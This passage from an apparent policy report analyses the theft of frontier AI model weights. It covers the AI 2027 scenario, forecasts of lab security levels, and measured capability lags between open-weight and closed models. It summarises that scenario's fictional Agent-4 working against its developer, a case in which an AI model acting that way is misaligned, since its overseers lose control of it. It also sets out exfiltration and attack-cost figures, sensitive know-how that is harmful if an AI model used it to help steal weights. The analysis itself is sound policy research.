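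Resilience is politically harder to achieve than nonproliferation. A president can restrict a handful of AI companies by decree, but resilience requires Congress to fund programmes, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities to act. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal government is bad at this kind of work. A government that chooses resilience over nonproliferation and then fails to fund it will have neither form of protection.

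The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep advanced models from bad actors may also divert money and political effort from upgrading computer systems. Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, prompted the warning. According to Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand now believe nobody can confine such abilities to well-meaning users.

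### The fear of ever-stricter controls

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a government serious about nonproliferation would have to keep adding restrictions. Guarding a few companies' models achieves little while comparable ones are free to download, so the government would also have to restrict open-weight models. Paying customers can misuse a model over the internet, so the government would have to restrict their access too. It might then license each release and control what researchers publish. Narayanan and Kapoor ask advocates of strong measures to say in advance where they would stop, including whether they would limit researchers' movement between countries.

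Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the historical evidence is mixed. After terrorists began using dynamite, Americans accepted a permanent expansion of government surveillance.

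Three features make an intervention "extraordinary" in their sense: it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, it burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this standard, a law requiring a company to secure its own weights is fairly mild, because although it is precautionary, it does not burden customers or open-weight developers. An emergency order that moved researchers to a sealed site would have all three features. Security also carries less risk of leading to stricter controls than nonproliferation in general does, because a company can protect its own weights without anyone banning other people's.

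### If open models are nearly as good

Kristian Stout (2026) makes a similar argument from economics in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3, which even sceptics rated about equal to the best public models of early 2026. Stout concludes that parts of the model market are becoming a commodity business, in which products differ little and customers choose by price.

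If he is right, a stolen model is worth only its advantage over the best free one, for as long as that advantage lasts. Suppose a company with no alternative would pay $10 million a month for a frontier model, or $60 million for six months. If an open-weight model did the job nine-tenths as well, the frontier model would be worth only $1 million a month more, or $6 million over the six months, which would give a thief little reason to take large risks.

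However, "nearly as good" depends on the task. Stout himself cites the analyst Ben Thompson's point that one model's output is not interchangeable with another's, and that what matters is the cost of completing a task. A free model may summarise documents almost as well as a frontier model. But if the task is to find an unknown flaw in a well-defended network, a model that fails is worth almost nothing, even if it is only slightly worse than one that succeeds. Frontier models could therefore be worth only a little more than free ones in most of the economy, but far more to a spy agency.

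Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that AI companies can probably escape the commodity business of selling models by selling products built on them, which customers then find hard to leave. This weakens the claim that open models will wipe out the companies' profits, but it also makes theft less likely to do so, because a thief who copies the weights doesn't get the customers, their data or the software those customers have built around the product.

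Kimi K3 is also imperfect evidence that rivals can catch up unaided. Stout reports that the White House accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. If fast followers depend on copying the leader's outputs, the gap could widen once the leader stops the copying, which would make stealing the weights more attractive. Later chapters cover distillation and measurements of the capability lag.

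### Replies that do not need short timelines

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that hostile users can do harm with AI before it is widely adopted. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical response to their first essay, adds that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than about the technology, and that states will have AI that can help design pathogens even if nobody releases highly capable open models. But this objection supports guarding weights from terrorists more than from large states, which on this account will have such models anyway.

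Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same tools. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them for free. They became mainly a defensive technology because defenders know their own systems better and have more access to them. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from April 2026, Nathan Lambert likewise notes that people called open-weight models extremely dangerous years ago. But attackers can have the advantage during the transition, as they did for a while when internet worms first appeared and 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and small agencies to be at real risk from AI too. A thief's few months of early access to a model would be dangerous for a hospital that takes months to fix a known flaw.

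A shortage of compute also complicates the diffusion view. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the cost of training a frontier model as insignificant for a state, but even a rich state may be unable to buy the chips. Toner notes that frontier training clusters may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer, so a country with thousands of chips but not hundreds of thousands could run a stolen model it could not have trained.

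A shortage of chips makes stealing a model more valuable for narrow purposes such as hacking or weapons design, but less valuable for use across a whole economy, which requires running far more copies of the model. Stout thinks the shortage is easing for China, whose chips are perhaps a generation behind but improving.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the frontier with what the public can get and put the gap at a few months at most, but outsiders can observe only released models. If a company uses a model internally for five months before releasing it, and rivals match it four months after its release, a thief who steals it on the first day gains nine months rather than four. This larger gap exists, and matters for hacking, however soon AGI arrives. It decides the rivalry between states only if the internal model can do something in those months that changes the outcome.

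In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with three people who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario that rapid gains in capability would be dangerous if they happened in secret. They want companies to tell the public quickly how capable their latest systems are. A company can do this without revealing its weights or training methods, so openness about capabilities doesn't conflict with security, though it does make it harder to hide from rivals that there is anything worth stealing.

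### The reply that does

A few months could matter a great deal if AI is accelerating its own development. This reply depends on short timelines, or at least on a fast, compounding speed-up in the near future. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and that the resulting models will overturn most of Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about what AI cannot do.

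Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept the condition. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. He and Kapoor also agreed in the joint statement that the world would not look normal if, within a decade, companies built and deployed AI that could do virtually everything people can.

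Those who expect AI to spread gradually doubt that fully automated research is close. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers produced by frontier AI agents, and they see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. This is useful evidence against fully automated research, but weaker evidence that a stolen model would have little value, because a model that can't produce a good paper alone can still speed up research by writing code and running experiments. The rejections are therefore compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly thanks to AI.

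Their more general answer is that slow institutions outside the laboratory would still limit the effect of faster progress inside it. That is plausible for medicine or law, which require clinical trials or changes to court procedures, but less so for a government that wants better cyberweapons, since it can use each new model within one agency. The diffusion view is therefore weakest where a stolen model speeds up research and the thief needs only a small organisation to use the results.

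### Ordinary security on the diffusion view

People who expect AI to spread gradually can still support protecting model weights. Stout opposes bans on open models and most export controls, but his recommendations include "Harden the laboratories". He thinks companies should show that they can keep their own AI agents inside a test environment before they ask governments to restrict anyone else's models. He also warns that a ban on open models would reward poor security, because it would protect the leading companies from competitors who had exploited their mistakes.

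Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the previous chapter's formula for weighing security against resilience because it needs a probability that AI will be strategically decisive. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for such a number, since there are no comparable past events to count, there is no precise model to calculate from, and experts' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

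Security at roughly SL3 is easy to justify whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. Its commercial benefits cover its cost if AI is normal, and it removes the easiest routes to theft if AI is not. SL5 is much harder to justify on both assumptions, because if AI turns out to be normal, a company will have slowed its research and lost staff to protect a model that rivals could match within months.

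## Scenarios and forecasts of a stolen model

The most detailed account of what a theft might do is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI overtakes people at all intellectual work by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four others, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. When it was published, the five writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

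Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true as written. If five independent steps each have a 70% chance, all five happen only 17% of the time. A scenario therefore can't establish how probable a theft is, but writing one can help the writer check whether the argument holds together, because it requires specific dates, chip counts and research speeds. Readers can also see assumptions that a general argument leaves out.

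### China steals Agent-2

In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the field. In mid-2026 its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its government has begun merging the country's AI companies into one project. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company will notice and tighten its security. Stealing the current model, Agent-1, would speed up Chinese research by nearly half. If the spies wait, they might get a better model, or they might find OpenBrain's defences too strong to break.

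AI 2027 describes a scenario in which China waits to steal a model until the AI company OpenBrain has Agent-2. By January 2027, Agent-2 is tripling the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research, and the company keeps it internal. China steals it in February, using an insider's administrator credentials to copy around 4% of a 3-terabyte file from each of about 25 servers. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. An AI that monitors traffic detects the unusual transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails, because it hasn't spent years getting spies into the right places.

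Dean, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, gives the numbers behind the scenario in his *Security Forecast*. The research multipliers cover only algorithmic progress, which makes up about half of all AI progress in the scenario.

| Date | OpenBrain's security level for weights | Size of the model file | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 2 TB | 1.05 | 1.02 |
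| December 2025 | 2 | 4 TB | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 8 TB | 2 | 1.5 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 10 TB | 5 | 4 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 8 TB | 25 | 10 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 TB | 1,000 | 200 |

DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain shrinks from six months in mid-2026 to two in August 2027, after the theft, but the gap in research progress grows. In mid-2026, AI makes OpenBrain's research 1.5 times as fast, so six months of its work equal nine months of work without AI. Between June and August 2027 that multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so two months of work equal at least 20 without AI. The stolen model keeps China in the race, but DeepCent still moves at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has 10% of the world's compute and OpenBrain has 20%.

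Dean's figure for April may still overstate the thief's multiplier. Under the square-root rule used earlier, a model that triples the leader's pace would give a thief with half the chips a multiplier of only 2.2. Dean gives DeepCent a multiplier of 4 two months after the theft. Either DeepCent has improved the model very quickly, or Dean thinks a shortage of chips matters less than the rule implies.

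### How the two governments react

Before the theft, the American President adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract but decides against nationalising the company. Afterwards, military and intelligence staff join the company's security team, and the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. These do little damage, because China has already put 40% of its AI compute in a hardened zone cut off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

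Everyone who works on OpenBrain's models then needs a security clearance, and the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers. By August the government is wiretapping employees and the Pentagon is planning strikes on Chinese data centres. Chinese hawks want action against Taiwan, and China's approaches about an arms control treaty produce no agreement.

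The theft matters most in the autumn, when OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The team wants to stop using the model, but opponents reply that DeepCent is only two months behind. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company carries on and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

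This is a concrete version of Aschenbrenner's argument that a short lead leaves no margin for safety. But both endings come after the theft, so the story cannot show that the same executives would have been careful if OpenBrain had kept its six-month lead.

### Assumptions behind the story

*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, explains why open-weight models have so little influence in the scenario. They lag the leading companies by a year or two, and the whole climb to superintelligence takes only about a year. So when the best private models pass human ability, the open-weight ones are only somewhat better than the best models of 2025. That lag now looks too long, since Kimi K3 roughly matched the best public models of about half a year earlier.

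The scenario's short timeline also depends on AI researchers making rapid progress without many more chips for experiments. Kokotajlo's team asked human researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but the same compute, and most expected to work somewhat faster. The scenario gets its speed by compounding many such modest gains, so the benefit of stealing the model depends on them too.

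These scenarios also make an assumption about China's motive. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) argued that China appears to be pursuing a different goal from the American companies, which want AGI that can improve itself. He thought China might steal weights, methods or chips both to help its own industry and to undermine American markets and influence. A government with those aims would have less reason to wait for a model that speeds up AI research before using its best way of breaking in. It might steal whatever its companies could use now, and do so more than once.

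### Dean's forecast of security levels

*AI 2027* concludes that no American AI project is on track to be secure against states by 2027. The reasoning is in Dean's forecast, which places a company at a given security level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its weights in under two months.

A company could meet this standard and still have its model stolen. An attacker who makes six independent attempts in a year, each with a 5% chance of success, has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. The standard also does not cover an attacker who takes three months to copy the file.

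Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in late 2024, mainly because he assumed that about 1,000 employees at such a company worked with the weights, which made insiders hard to guard against. He thought Google might already be at level 3 and expected the others to reach it during 2026, once their models sped up research enough to justify restricting the fast connections out of their data centres.

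After the theft in the scenario, the government helps OpenBrain move from security level 3 to level 5 in about 12 months. Dean based this estimate partly on a poll of ten people at an online session in January 2025. They gave a 33% chance that the government would raise security to level 5 within six months of learning that China had stolen a model with strong hacking skills. They also gave a data centre the size of OpenAI's Stargate a 42% chance of reaching level 5 before 2028. Dean adjusted this upwards because AI and the government both move quickly in the scenario, so his date for level 5 depends on the rest of the scenario coming true.

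The larger poll took place on 16 November 2024, during a scenario-planning session at a workshop on AI security in Berkeley. Of the 30 participants, 27 answered, anonymously:

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal a frontier model's weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No AI company will achieve SL5 for its weights voluntarily, without legal pressure and government help | 17 | 5 | 5 |
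| If AI security were the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion, a whole frontier project could reach SL5 in under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

People who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about theft more than other security professionals do. Even if the 27 respondents had been a random sample, the 78% who expected a theft would be consistent with a share of about 59% to 89% in the wider group. The wording also hides differences in confidence, since someone who thinks a theft 55% likely and someone almost certain of it can both agree that it will "most likely" happen. The second statement combines legal pressure with practical help, so the answers cannot show which of them companies need more.

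The participants' low opinion of company security has some later support. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that people in its discussions of AI and cyber risk thought many laboratories still protected themselves much like universities or start-ups, even as their weights gained strategic value. Neither group, though, measured how much difference a theft would make. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually could agree with all three statements in Dean's table.

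### The forecast at the end of 2026

AI progress has been somewhat slower than the scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at roughly 70% to 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo are grading their own work, and the result depends on which measures they include and how they combine them.

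Their timelines lengthened during 2025 and then shortened again, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The milestone they track is when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update changed little, though continuing at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring the milestone in mid-2027.

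In the scenario, the theft happens 22 months after publication, a date that has not yet arrived. At 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, the equivalent moment would fall between about May and November 2027.

Several of the conditions for the theft are close to those in the scenario. Lifland and colleagues cite a Chinese lag of about seven months, compared with six in the scenario, and still consider 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of compute. *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which reviews Aschenbrenner's predictions, puts two leading Chinese models only three to six months behind. In the scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. METR's findings at Anthropic imply a speedup of about 1.8-fold, though the two figures are not strictly comparable.

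The security forecast is harder to grade. In the scenario, OpenBrain has reached SL3 by mid-2026, and press reports in December placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below that level. Lifland and colleagues doubt that the two companies deserve that rating, because they are not yet secure against their own AI agents, but add that the companies may do better at protecting the weights specifically.

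The scenario's clearest miss is its prediction of a Chinese national AI project. Lifland and colleagues think they would probably have heard by now if the government had merged the country's AI efforts and made computing power a top priority. Without such a project, the scenario is weaker, because China would have no single organisation ready to use a stolen model, and American sabotage after a theft might do more damage if China's chips were not in a sealed site.

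Distillation gives Chinese developers another way to benefit from American models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that it bypasses the defences that protect the weights. If distillation works well enough, a state has less need to risk stealing the weights. But a lack of publicly known weight thefts would not be strong evidence that none had happened. Dean's ten participants gave only a 47% chance that the US government would discover a theft by a state within a month, and the government might not announce it.

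### Other scenarios and exercises

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, published a later scenario, Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*. In it, OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of two American rivals, and DeepCent is more than six months behind. China has spies in each of the leading American companies and again steals Agent-2. Veld (2026) borrowed OpenBrain, DeepCent and Agent-2 from *AI 2027* and added the two American rivals, so the scenario is more a variation on *AI 2027* than independent support for it.

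*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a RAND exercise on how officials might respond to a sudden change in the race to AGI. Players advise the President, and a facilitator acts as National Security Advisor. The players first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support.

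The players' disagreement would also apply to a theft, although neither event is one. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Others, who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity, were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with China. The players also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether an advantage would last. Officials would need to make the same judgement after a theft, and in *AI 2027* they have only months to do it.

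### One theft or several

Critics of *AI 2027* think it is too optimistic in having China steal the weights only once. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence has had people inside OpenBrain for years by February 2027 and knows its systems well. One spy passes on algorithmic secrets until August. It seems odd that such an attacker would fail to get Agent-3 or Agent-4.

In the scenario, OpenBrain responds to the theft partly by closing many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so that another such theft would take more than three months. By Dean's figures, stealing a 10-terabyte file within two months means moving about 5 terabytes a month. That is only 2 megabytes a second, which many home internet connections can manage, so OpenBrain has to limit its outgoing traffic very tightly.

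This defence gets weaker if models shrink. Dean himself forecasts that the file will shrink to 5 terabytes by December 2027, and the one China steals in the story is only 3 terabytes. A thief might also compress the file, or take only what the later stages of training changed. If the limits mean that stealing 10 terabytes takes three months, stealing 2 terabytes would take 18 days.

A better reply is that few models matter in a fast takeoff. OpenBrain has only three important ones in 2027 before its security becomes very good: Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4. A second theft would give China two of the three. Thefts also take time to prepare. If each needs four months, an attacker can carry out three in a one-year takeoff but 15 in five years of slower progress. Repeated theft is therefore more likely if AI develops slowly, but each stolen model is less likely to be decisive.

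By the scenario's own numbers, a second theft would justify a very risky operation, even though China is only two or three months behind by then. At a multiplier of 25, two months of OpenBrain's research equal more than four years of unaided work. Defenders of the scenario also argue that so small a gap would make a second theft not worth the trouble, but some Chinese officials in the story propose trying again.

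The limit of one theft therefore depends mostly on the security clampdown, which depends on someone noticing that theft. If the monitoring had failed in February, China could have returned for Agent-3 by the same route. A thief would also have more targets in the real industry than in the story. *AI 2027* put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found the top American companies zero to two months apart. A thief shut out of one company could get nearly as good a model from another, so a clampdown would have to cover all of them.

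## Measurements of how long a stolen model keeps its value

A stolen model loses its special value once the thief could have got an equally good one by other means. For a criminal group, that happens when someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. For China, it may happen earlier, when a Chinese company has finished such a model but not yet released it. Until then, only the thief and the owner can freely use a model that good.

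The closest available measure of how long a stolen model keeps its value is the capability lag, which several groups estimated in 2026. Their estimates for one Chinese model range from about two months to about eight, so both sides of the argument about theft can cite an estimate that supports their position.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Almost all published lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one today. Someone who steals the leader's newest model needs to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to match that model unaided. This lag usually has to be forecast, while past results are enough to calculate the backward-looking one.

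The two are equal only if leader and follower improve at the same speed. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. The blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, 13.8. At those speeds, Anthropic gains 8 points in just under four months, but Moonshot needs about seven.

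For Kimi K3, released in July, scaling01 calculated both lags. The model matched public American models that were 4.4 to 5.3 months older. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would not match Mythos Preview until late December, 8.6 months after Anthropic gave it to selected users on 7 April. A trend line through all the leading Chinese models gave a lag of 11 months. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos since 24 February, so a thief who took it that day would have gained another six weeks.

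Moonshot seems to have been somewhat faster than this. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a different index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, beat Anthropic's Fable 5. Because scaling01 had rated Fable 5 almost level with Mythos Preview, Moonshot took about seven months to roughly match Mythos Preview, if the two indexes are comparable.

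Raschka's figures also show that a backward-looking lag doesn't measure how far ahead the current leader is. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, but the leader by then was Fable 5.2 with 368. The lag would be 93 days whether Fable 5.2 had scored 340 or 400, although stealing it would be worth far more if it had scored 400. The lag also depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

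### Why the same model can be two months behind or eight

The longest lag for a recent model comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with the probability

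**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. It scored 800 on CAISI's scale, while the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

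DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. Developers can choose which benchmarks to report, but CAISI committed to its set before seeing the scores and included tests that developers could not have trained on. On a well-known public test of software engineering, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek V4 was slightly ahead in mathematics, but both models scored above 90%, so those tests could show little difference between them.

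Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Companies train their models on tasks that resemble public benchmarks, and sometimes on the questions themselves, which raises the models' scores more than their usefulness. Private tests can underrate models. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 on cloud chips it had set up itself, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results as a check.

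In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag of about six months. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed level with GPT-5.2 from the previous December. This is weak evidence that the gap was closing, because the two results concern different companies' models and the July tests left out the abstract-reasoning benchmark on which DeepSeek V4 had done badly.

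The measured lag depends more on the choice of test than on the choice of model. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives most of its weight to coding and AI agent tasks, produces much shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses it to compare hundreds of open-weight models with closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

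| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro: months behind | GLM-5.2: months behind |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own comparison | About 2 | Under 2 (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 |
| AISI, attack on a simulated network | More than 7 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, all subjects | About 8 | About 6 |

Kimi K3 caused alarm in July for the same reason. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but then Kimi K3 beat the newest American models at building web pages. It was only about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index. However, scaling01 noticed that the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had published included no tests of hacking, biology or demanding mathematics. Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on Epoch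 AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems.

Extrapolating from one index is even riskier. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in open models' shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index, which reached zero on 3 December. Dborin did not believe the result, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while the lag in most other subjects had grown slightly. On 3 December, Raschka's measurement of the gap was 93 days.

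It is not clear whether followers are catching up faster. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI found that the gap in hacking skills had narrowed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the time to catch up halves with each era of AI. It measures the time from the leader's release to the first open-weight model that equalled it, the forward-looking lag that matters to a thief. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current era they took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2. A pattern from three eras, based on models and benchmarks that the analysts picked themselves, is a weak basis for a forecast. Still, the recent figures are actual catch-up times and fall within the range of the better backward-looking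 estimates.

### Hacking skills

A spy agency would probably value a stolen model for a few abilities, so an average over many subjects may be the wrong measure. Hacking is the best-measured of these abilities. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did as well as the best models from four months earlier, a shorter lag than the six to ten months seen for most of 2025.

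AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stops because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Either weakness would matter to a thief who wanted a model for real break-ins.

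Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's October 2026 figure for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2 and the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index.

A model that is only months behind overall can still lack a particular ability entirely. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to use a flaw to run any program it chose on the victim's computer, which is the most serious kind of attack such flaws allow. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. CAISI had switched off the filters around the American models, so they were tested in the form a thief would have rather than the form a customer can buy.

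That advantage did not last long. GLM-5.3 appeared by mid-August, and Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of testing with security companies, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that the model could build complete attacks without help, as Mythos Preview could. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in stressing the dangers of an open one, but Epoch AI reached a compatible result. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

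So someone who had stolen Mythos Preview at its release to build attacks of this kind would have had between four and five months before anyone could download a substitute. The substitute may have been weaker overall, since Barry's six to seven months, counted back from GLM-5.3's launch, put it level with the frontier of early 2026, before Mythos Preview came out. A model can gain the ability an attacker needs while it is still behind the frontier on average.

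### How many months a theft buys

The length of exclusive use can be estimated with simple addition:

**exclusive use = time from theft to release + forward-looking lag after release − time to get the model running**

Suppose a thief copies a model two months before its release, and open-weight models match it four months after the release. The thief has six months, less the time needed to set up the chips and software. If that takes a month, five are left. The other rows change one assumption at a time, except that the last returns to a theft two months before release:

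| Case | Theft to release | Lag after release | Set-up | Exclusive use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen two months after release | −2 months | 4 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Stolen on the day of release | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Stolen two months before release | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Stolen seven months before release | 7 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Same early theft, with the longer lag forecast for Moonshot | 2 | 8.6 | 1 | 9.6 |

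A seven-month delay between finishing a model's training and releasing it is realistic. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release by OpenAI. They assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5, a related model, more widely. Selected users got access to Mythos in April, so it was wholly internal for closer to two months.

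If the company never releases the model, the clock runs differently. Competitors cannot study the model or train on its answers, so they will probably take longer than four months to match it. (The next chapter covers how followers catch up.)

The sum overstates the time gained by a state with its own AI industry, because that state's companies also have internal models. If a Chinese company finishes a model a month before publishing it, and the Chinese government can use it during that month, the theft gains China a month less. If Chinese companies held their models back as long as American ones do, stealing a model before release would gain China little more time than the lag between public models. But Chinese companies seem to release sooner. scaling01 suggests that American companies' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the gap.

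### What else makes a stolen model lose value

A thief with few chips gets less value from each month of having a stolen model, as the earlier table of research multipliers showed. The largest models are also the hardest to run many copies of. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Mythos reportedly has around 10 trillion.

A cheaper model can replace a stolen one before it is as good, because an attacker can make up for lower skill with more attempts. At list prices, one full attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and would have cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost the same as one with Opus 4.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable American model succeeded in seven of ten. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 12 attempts give a 72% chance of at least one success,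 which is about the American model's success rate on a single attempt. Repeated attempts work only if failures do no harm. AISI's network has no defenders, but on a real network the first few failures might give the attacker away.

For criminals with no access to a data centre, the date that matters may be when a model of the same ability can run on an ordinary computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that this takes a year or less.

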